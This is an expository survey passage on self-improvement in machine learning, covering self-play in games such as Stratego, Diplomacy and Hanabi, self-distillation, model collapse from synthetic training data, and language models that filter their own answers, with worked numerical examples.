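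Straka and colleagues went further and also removed the past opponents and the designed rewards, so one network played only its current self and was rewarded only for winning. The game was Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, where each player sees only the area around their own territory and tries to capture the opponent's base. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of them had 256 games in which to find a trick that always worked against the fixed program, and evidently didn't find one.

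The program still needed some help with exploration. A network that moves at random almost never captures a distant base, so it gets no useful feedback. In the first training games, the bases were therefore only two to six steps apart, and the distance grew as the network improved.

Straka and colleagues played the ladder games with a network whose weights were a running average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They suspect that averaging preserves answers to opponents the newest network no longer meets, which would provide part of the benefit of a league with less computation. The averaged network was ahead of the newest one at every check after the early stages, by 65 Elo on average.

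The clearest evidence against the need for a league comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Hidden information creates its own cycles in self-play. If a program bluffs often, its copy learns to challenge. Bluffing stops working, so the program stops doing it. The copy then stops challenging, and bluffing works again. The solution is to bluff the right proportion of the time, but a learner that overreacts will keep overshooting it.

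Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, damped these swings in their program Ataraxos. One term in training pulls the program's choices of moves towards random play, and other terms limit how far each update can change them. The pull and the updates both start large and shrink as training continues, so the program learns quickly at first and then stabilizes. When the team weakened the pull too fast, the program improved rapidly but then lost the variety it needed to keep learning. They also found that lowering the learning rate on a schedule was crucial for avoiding a plateau late in training.

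The Stratego program Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself and no human games. It then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who knew that it wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Niemeijer won one, drew four and lost fifteen. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, had used about 5.5 billion games and an estimated $3 million or more without reaching the top human level. The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

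These results don't show that plain self-play could master StarCraft. Cycles were only one of AlphaStar's two problems. The other was that StarCraft requires long sequences of actions that are worthless until a player gets all of them right, and neither Stratego nor Generals.io has anything like them.

### Conventions

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy scores at least 50% on average against any opponent, so a program that has found one through self-play needs to know nothing about other players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this guarantee disappears once players gain from cooperating, even with unlimited computing power. The paper gives the example of programs that invent a language by talking to each other, which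 would almost certainly not invent English.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they both get its value; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9.

In self-play, a program controls both players and soon learns to pull, say, lever 4 every time, for a perfect score of 1. Another program with the same training settles on lever 7. Paired with each other, they score 0. If every program arbitrarily picks one of the nine levers worth 1, two strangers can expect to score 1/9. They should both pull the 0.9 lever instead, because it is the only one that stands out. A program trained by self-play will never learn this, because it already scores 1 with itself.

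### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, all the orders take effect at once, and whoever holds a majority of the centres wins. A unit can support another player's attack. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the rules are designed so that nobody can win without help. In the no-press variant, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

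*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. The researchers first had to solve an exploration problem, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders per turn. In one position, exactly two of Austria's options dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead took sets of orders that already looked good and changed the orders of a few neighbouring units.

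In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA became superhuman without any human data. In the seven-player game, a program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but DORA underperformed against six human-trained programs. Each way of playing worked best among players who shared it. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an earlier self-play program from 2019 had shown the same pattern, getting stronger among self-play programs and weaker among programs that imitated people.

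Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helps, but the program still drifts away from human habits as it trains. For their 2022 program, Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues made the drift costly. During planning, each player maximises

expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

where π is the player's own choice of probabilities for its moves, τ is the imitation network's, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing. Leaving aside a term that fades as planning goes on, the solution gives each move a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's average reward.

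Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the player chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it chooses B 86% of the time. A move that people choose once in a million games stays very rare in both cases, even if it is worth a point more than A. The player can therefore improve on human play by choosing better among the moves people make, but it rarely adopts a convention people have never seen. Diplodocus plans as if the other players had a range of λ values, including high ones, and uses a low one for its own moves. In effect, it expects the others to play like people and looks for a strong response.

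Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third in an Elo model.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand but their own. They take turns playing a card, discarding one or giving a hint about a partner's cards, such as which ones are blue. They try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25. Hints are scarce, so good teams give them meanings beyond the literal ones.

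Hu and colleagues trained two-player teams by self-play and then paired players from separate training runs, a setup they call *cross-play*. They tested two additions to a self-play method called SAD. One trains the network to also predict which cards are playable, and the other is their own method, Other-Play.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
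| SAD + card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + card prediction + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show that one method produces partners that can't work with anyone else. In one SAD pairing, a player hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play uses the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. In every training game, it relabels the colours separately for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A convention such as "blue means discard" then fails, and the program has to find one that works however the colours are labelled. That convention can still be a secret code, as when one player used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

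The team also tried training a population of agents together, but this did not produce good cross-play. That makes sense in the lever game, where a whole population can agree on lever 4 as easily as one program can. Training against varied opponents made AlphaStar more robust, but it doesn't help here because a larger group that trains together still develops its own conventions.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each of two programs. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play program, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with a self-play program. The self-play program had scored about 21 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, so it was not an unusually bad partner for its kind. Cross-play between near-identical programs therefore overestimates how well they will do with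 people.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) shows that separately trained programs can play together about as well as copies of the same program. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 with copies and 17.36 in cross-play, where partners are trained separately. A basic version of the new method, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 with copies and 20.41 in cross-play. The drawback is that a program without conventions loses points with partners that would have understood them.

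Progress in self-play hasn't removed this difficulty. Ataraxos raised the two-player record to 24.65 points, with a perfect score in 78% of games, but it was playing with copies of itself. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language-model agents write Hanabi programs to play with programs that other agents wrote independently. The agents are told that they can't measure their score with these partners while they work, and that the program with the highest self-play score isn't necessarily the best partner.

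### What had to come from outside

Of these games, only StarCraft seemed to need both human data and a population of opponents, called a league. AlphaStar learned strategies from human games that it would not have found by itself, and the league mainly kept it from losing the ability to beat old strategies. The broader claim that a league is necessary in games with hidden information and cycles of strategies that beat one another was wrong for Stratego and Generals.io, where carefully tuned self-play was enough. Whether StarCraft needs a league is still undecided, because no one has yet tried the newer methods there at full scale.

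The prediction about conventions has held because, however well the training is tuned, games against copies contain no information about which of many workable conventions a stranger will use. Of the five limits, this one lies in the check, which rewards agreement with a copy when the aim is agreement with somebody else. The missing information can be quite small. Hanabi programs became much better partners once their designers built in the fact that colours are interchangeable. Human habits in Diplomacy follow no such simple rule, so the successful program learned them from records of human games.

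## Training on a model's own output: self-distillation and model collapse

In the game programs, the rules determined who had won, so even a program that played only itself got some correct feedback from outside. A model that trains on its own output may get none. If one network labels a set of pictures and a second network learns from those labels, the second gets no signal when a label is wrong. The argument for a plateau is that a copy can't contain more knowledge than its original and will add some errors of its own, so over many rounds the errors should accumulate.

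Self-distillation tests this argument directly. If it is right, a student trained on its teacher's outputs should never beat the teacher.

### Students that beat their teachers

In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second one of the same design from scratch to match the first one's outputs. The second network did better than the first at both classifying images and modelling language.

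A common explanation is that a network's outputs contain more information than the original labels. A picture's label might be "dog", while a trained network might give the picture a 90% chance of being a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a truck. The student can learn directly from these probabilities that this dog looks rather like a wolf, which the teacher had to learn from many other pictures.

Xie and colleagues went further in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). They trained a teacher model on labelled photographs and used it to label 300 million new ones. They then trained a larger student model on both sets, while distorting its pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network. The student became the next teacher, and the process was repeated. The final model classified 88.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, two points more than the previous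 best, which had used 3.5 billion tagged pictures from Instagram. The student could do more than copy its teacher because it was larger and trained on new photographs. Those photographs were real, although the teacher had labelled some of them incorrectly.

### Why a few rounds help and many hurt

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett explained the gain from pure copying in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). *Regularisation* is a penalty on complicated solutions, which discourages a model from fitting the noise in its data. Each round of self-distillation applies the penalty again, to predictions that earlier rounds have already smoothed. This reduces overfitting at first, but the predictions eventually shrink to zero, according to the summary of the result in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024).

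An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose the data contain a broad trend with a true size of 10, and a wiggle of size 4 that is pure noise, so its true size is 0. Each fit keeps 95% of the trend and 50% of the wiggle.

| Fit | Trend | Wiggle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.50 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 9.03 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 0.50 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 0.00 | 16.1 |

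The second model contains less information than the first but is more accurate, because most of what it lost was noise. So the copy argument is right that information is lost, but that doesn't mean the copy performs worse. By the third fit, though, there is little noise left to remove, and the model is mostly losing the trend.

Language models that train on their own answers can follow a similar curve. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. They argue that the late rounds amount to self-distillation on the model's most confident outputs. To measure how much was new in each round, they trained a small language model on the previous round's text and tested how much worse it predicted the new round's text. By round 3, one round before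 accuracy peaked, it predicted the new text no worse than the old.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

A newer method, *on-policy self-distillation*, gives the teacher something the student lacks. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one language model plays both parts. As the student, it sees a problem and writes a solution. As the teacher, it sees the problem and a reference solution, and it computes which words should come next at each point in the student's attempt. Training adjusts the student to reduce

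Σ D( q(next word | problem, reference, attempt so far) ‖ π(next word | problem, attempt so far) )

where q gives the teacher's probabilities, π gives the student's, D measures how far apart they are, and the sum runs over the words of the attempt. "On-policy" means that the attempts are the student's own, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

Suppose the problem is 2x + 6 = 10 and the student has written "2x =". The student gives a 60% probability to "16", the result of adding 6 to 10 instead of subtracting it. The teacher is given the answer, x = 2, so it puts nearly all its probability on "4", and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A reward for the final answer would show that the attempt was wrong, but not where.

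*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other information a teacher can be given, such as a demonstration or the result of a failed test. The method depends on this extra information. If teacher and student had the same weights and were given the same text, q and π would be identical, the sum would be zero and the student would learn nothing. The program that kept drawing against itself at tic-tac-toe was stuck for much the same reason.

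### Refitting a bell curve

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models that train on their predecessors' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. Early on, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

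The simplest example needs no neural network. Start with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Draw M samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them, throw the samples away, draw M more from the new curve, and so on. The variance shrinks for the following reason:

1. Measured from the true mean μ, the average squared distance of the samples is σ², on average.
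2. The fit has to use the mean of the samples, because it has no access to μ. The squared distance between the two means is σ²/M, on average.
3. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to μ, and the average squared distance is smaller by exactly the amount in step 2. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ² − σ²/M, or σ²(1 − 1/M).
4. The same thing happens in every round, so after n rounds the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

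With M = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance, and after 100 rounds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by M − 1 instead of M when they compute the variance. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) notes that the expected variance then stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance still falls to zero in practically every run. Both results can hold because an average can stay constant while most runs shrink. For example, if each round multiplies a number by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chances, its average never changes, because a few runs become enormous. But one round of each kind leaves only 0.75 of the number, so nearly every run shrinks toward zero. With 100 samples and the corrected formula, a typical run still keeps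 only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds.

The mean also drifts. With 100 samples, each fit moves it by about a tenth of a standard deviation in a random direction, and nothing pulls it back. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected error in the theorem by Shumailov and colleagues grows without limit because of this drift, not the loss of variety. In terms of the five limits, this process lacks a check, since nothing compares the fitted curve with the original data after the first round.

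For text, the equivalent of the bell curve is a table of word frequencies. If a word occurs once in a large corpus, a new corpus of the same size sampled from those frequencies has about a 37% chance of not containing it. Once the word is gone, later rounds of sampling can't bring it back. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs λ times has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

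Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar model to argue that collapse is not a practical threat. The number of rounds before total collapse, when only one word is left, is proportional to the size of the corpus, so they conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. Their conclusion is reasonable for total collapse but much too reassuring about rare words, some of which disappear in the first round.

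### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran their main experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which means they continued training an existing model on this narrower material. They then built the next generation's training set:

1. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. For each block, the model wrote the next 64 tokens. It used *beam search*, which keeps track of the five most probable continuations as it goes.
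3. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained on it.

They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and averaged 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Later generations trained for five passes through the artificial data, with none of the original articles. The paper says performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell slightly and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

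In a second set of runs, each generation trained for ten passes over data that included a random 10% of the original articles. Performance got only slightly worse.

The text deteriorated more obviously than the scores. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that repetition was causing the collapse, so they penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled.

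The experiment shows that a language model can degrade in a few generations, much sooner than the bell-curve calculation would suggest for a large dataset. Beam search probably contributed, because it favours likely wording and so removes unusual text in every round, in addition to the text lost by chance. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models degraded faster when the text-generation settings favoured probable words more strongly.

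### Keeping the old data

In most of the early experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested adding it to the earlier data instead. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated as many new stories as the original collection held, and the next model was trained from scratch. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when new stories replaced the old ones, but when the old stories were kept, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

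The "real" data in this experiment were synthetic too, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. That doesn't affect the comparison, but "real" here means only the data the loop started from.

They also proved the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round has T examples, and random noise with variance σ² affects the answers. After n rounds, the expected errors are

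replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

adding: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When new data replace the old, each model keeps all of its predecessor's error and adds new noise. When data accumulate, batch i is only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the weights only 1/i as far and adds 1/i² to the squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether the accumulating models did better only because they had more data. They did this by replacing the old data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic data. The error then grows with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit but rises very slowly. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's.

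| Rounds | Replace | Replace with larger sets | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The last column shows neither runaway decline nor improvement. After 100 rounds, the model has 100 times as much data as the first one, but its error is 63% larger. With 100 batches of real data, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of its starting value. Keeping the old data therefore protects a model from collapse but gives it nothing new to learn, which is the plateau we would expect from the copy argument.

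The bell curve behaves similarly. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that when new samples replace the old ones, the curve keeps some variance only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from round to round. When samples accumulate, adding a steady number each round is enough.

Adding data works better in some settings than in others. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites later theory showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions. The amount of real data needed also varies. Keeping 10% of the original text was nearly enough for OPT-125m, but in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models given 10% fresh data in each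 round kept drifting from the original data.

### How much harm a small share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. They too studied linear regression, but they held the synthetic share of the data fixed and let the total grow. If p is that share and n the total number of examples, the error is approximately

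σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The model ends up learning a blend of the two rules, which is off by p times the difference between them, and squaring that gives p²c². The error can never fall below this floor unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

The abstract states that even 1% of synthetic data "can still lead to model collapse", where collapse means that more data stops helping. This report calls that a ceiling. How much it matters depends on p², which is tiny when the synthetic fraction p is small. If σ² = 1, c² = 1 and d = 100, 10% synthetic data puts a floor of 0.01 on the error, and the ordinary error from limited data is larger than that until the model has 10,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data the floor is 0.0001, and the two are equal at a million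 examples.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe collapse as highly sensitive to even a minimal share of synthetic data, and list it as a bottleneck for self-improving AI systems. The theory supports the narrower claim that a small share of bad data eventually stops further gains, but possibly at a very high level of accuracy.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment showed only a slowdown.

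The two sides contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stays bounded, and Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it stops falling. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited increase in error, loss of rare cases and a change in how much extra data helps. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse hadn't happened.

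### What a checker adds

All these results are about unchecked synthetic data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied the effect of removing bad examples. They trained a model on 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. It got 20.2% of test problems right to within 1%. The model could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was good enough 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

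The model then solved new problems, and its answers became training data for new models. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the model that had produced them. When a checker kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled. A new model could match the old one even if the checker let through roughly half of the wrong answers, provided it kept all the right ones.

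A simple formula gives the limit for an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the checker keeps a share φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. The right answers outnumber the wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If a checker keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, training on the kept answers works as long as the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time. Without a checker, right and wrong answers are kept at the same rate, and the limit falls to 50%. In the idealised task, the new model is always right when the generator's error rate is below the limit and always wrong when it is above, but real models change more gradually.

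This gets around the copy argument because the checker adds outside information with each yes-or-no judgment. But the checker's knowledge then limits how far the model can improve. Yi, Liu and colleagues (*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, 2025) studied repeated rounds of training with a checker that has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the truth and rejects outputs too far from that estimate. The model improves at first because filtering removes noise. Over many rounds, however, it converges on the checker's estimate, errors included, so the gains level off and may reverse.

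In one experiment, an image model started with 500 handwritten digits and retrained itself for 40 rounds on filtered output. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degenerated badly. The improvement therefore came from the filter as well as the original 500 images.

### Running out of human text

The question became more pressing because developers were using up human-written text quickly. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The 2024 version estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that, if trends continued, models would be training on all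 of it between 2026 and 2032.

The first forecast failed, and the same researchers replaced it. They had treated "high-quality text" as a fairly fixed category of books, papers, encyclopedias and similar sources. Since then, developers have learned to find good text in ordinary web pages, often by having a language model grade them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collection, DCLM, which allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to reach 64% on a broad knowledge test with 40% less computing than the previous best. Developers can also train on the same text several times.

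The second forecast is undecided, since its window runs until 2032 and few leading developers now publish how much text they use. Even if it comes true, progress would stop only if nothing could replace new human text, and synthetic data is the obvious candidate to replace it.

### What developers do with synthetic data

Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, is a well-documented early example. Synthetic data, much of it written by GPT-4o from passages of human text, made up about 40% of its training mixture. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 56% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science reasoning, against 51% for GPT-4o, so the student model again beat its teacher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3% against GPT-4o's 39%. Phi-4's size explains at least part of that gap, because a small model can't store as many facts, but synthetic text is also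 likely to miss rare facts.

Many developers now have a model rewrite human text instead of writing new text from scratch. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot compared ways of training a model on the same encyclopedia articles. The model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. The rewrites contained no new facts, but the model evidently learned the facts better from varied wording. As with the born-again networks, changing the form of the information improved the result.

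The kind of synthetic text matters a good deal. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no harm from one round of training on rewritten web text mixed with natural text. It also found that most of the benefits of synthetic data came from rewrites, while invented textbook-style material often made models worse, even when most of the mixture was natural. By September 2026, *It's All Training* (2026) had proposed a fully synthetic recipe.

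Developers who run several rounds can avoid the conditions that produce collapse. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), each round generates new questions aimed at the model's current weaknesses, and a strong external labeller answers them. The next model is trained on these examples and all the earlier ones, starting from the same base model each time rather than from the previous model's weights.

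### Which predictions described real training

The most dramatic results came from a procedure that no major developer uses, in which all the original data is deleted after the first model is trained, and each later model trains only on unchecked samples from the one before. The prediction that models would degrade has held under its stated conditions, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still correctly calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues stated their conditions fairly clearly, warning against "indiscriminate" use of generated text and recommending preserving the original data.

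Popular accounts often left out those conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a 2023 article that said AI-written text, "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous to the model being trained". That prediction failed, since phi-4 did well on training data that was 40% synthetic.

The warning about a fixed share of unchecked data is harder to dismiss, because text collected from the web now includes some written by AI. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies assume a trainer who controls the loop, knows which model produced the data or has correct labels. Someone downloading web pages may meet none of these conditions. Models trained since 2023 have become much stronger despite the growing amount of AI text online, but better methods and more computing could have hidden a modest loss in quality. Nobody has published a measurement of the error floor for a leading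 model, so this prediction remains undecided.

Schaeffer and colleagues reject most of the alarming forecasts, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast. Such a loss would barely change an average score, so researchers would have to look for it by testing successive models on uncommon facts, minority dialects and other material that appears only a few times in the original data.

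## Language models that judge their own answers

A checker can keep self-training from going wrong because it brings in information from outside the model. For many tasks, such as writing a clear essay or giving sound advice, no program can certify the result, and human graders are slow and expensive. So developers have tried using the model as its own judge. It writes several answers to a question, scores them, and trains on the ones it scored highest.

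The objection is that the same weights produce both the answers and the scores, so training can only reinforce what the model already rates highly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this objection to the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem behind the argument that a copy can't contain more knowledge than its original.

The theorem is correct, but a model may contain information that its answers don't show. Most people would struggle to find the factors of 8,633 but could easily check 89 × 97 by multiplying. If a model is similarly better at recognising good answers than at producing them, training on its own judgments could improve its answers without adding any information.

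### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model's own judgement keeps − accuracy of all its answers

If the gap is zero or negative, the judgement gives training nothing useful to pass on.

An invented example shows why the gap closes. A model answers each of 100 questions correctly 40% of the time. When it judges its answers to 60 of the questions, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It has a misconception about the other 40, so it accepts 20% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If the model wrote many answers to each question and picked the one it accepted most often, it would be right on the first 60 questions and wrong on the other 40.

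Each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the accepted answers in the proportions in which they occur. On one of the 60 questions, the first round keeps 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 right answers for every 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 wrong ones, so the new model is right 73% of the time. If the judgement never changes, training goes like this:

| Round | Right on the 60 | Right on the 40 | Right overall | At least one right in ten tries |
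|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 14% | 49% | 91% |
| 2 | 91% | 4% | 56% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 59% | 64% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.3% | 60% | 61% |

The gains are 9, 7, 3 and 1 points. They shrink because filtering needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, and by round 3 the model gives almost the same answer to a question every time. As the last column shows, the original model could nearly always produce a right answer within ten tries, but training has removed the right answers that the model rated poorly.

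The plateau depends on the judge repeating its mistakes. This judge is right 56% of the time, averaged over all the questions. An equally accurate judge that made its mistakes at random, rather than always on the same 40 questions, would take the model to about 99% in 20 rounds.

Song and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They ran four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through repeated rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each model reasoned about its own answers before accepting or rejecting them. At all four sizes, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of getting at least one right answer rose when it had a few tries and fell when it had many, as in the table. When that model judged its answers without reasoning first, the gap closed after one round.

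Some of the apparent progress came from learning to put answers in the format the test required, not from better reasoning. This is why the two smaller models gained more in the first round than the gap allowed.

On some tasks, models are no better at checking answers than at producing them. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement added less than one percentage point, because checking an answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it. A finished sudoku is easy to check, and on small puzzles filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, apparently because they were too weak to do even the checking.

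### Sharpening

Audrey Huang and colleagues describe this kind of training as *sharpening*, which moves probability towards the answers the model already scores highly. Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

A model needs training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts with "seven" 60% of the time, then splits evenly between three endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. It starts with "eight" the other 40% of the time and almost always finishes the same way, which gives that answer a probability of 38%. If the model always takes the most likely next word, it starts with "seven" and gives a 20% answer instead of the 38% one. Finding the most probable complete answer can be extremely hard, even though computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

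The researchers had models write 50 answers to each question, then trained them on the most probable one. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, became 19% more accurate on a set of competition maths problems, relative to its usual word-by-word answers, but only 2% more accurate on GSM8K. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which someone without an answer key might not have been able to identify.

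They also proved a limit on any method that learns by sampling answers and looking up their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of samples the method needs grows in proportion to how rare the favoured answer is. If the model gives that answer once in a thousand tries, the method needs on the order of a thousand samples to find it.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version that recomputes the scores with the latest model in every round. In a simple case, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If three answers start at 40%, 35% and 25%, the most likely answer rises to 46%, 58%, 73% and 89% over four rounds. This happens whether or not that answer is right, so if the right answer started at 35%, the model ends up almost never giving it. This matches the objection, but the process still raises accuracy if the leading answer is usually right.

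### Votes and second looks

Majority voting uses the same tendency. The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer wins. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with one answer each, 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. When three copies of the model debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, they solved 83.0%, less than a vote among the same number of responses.

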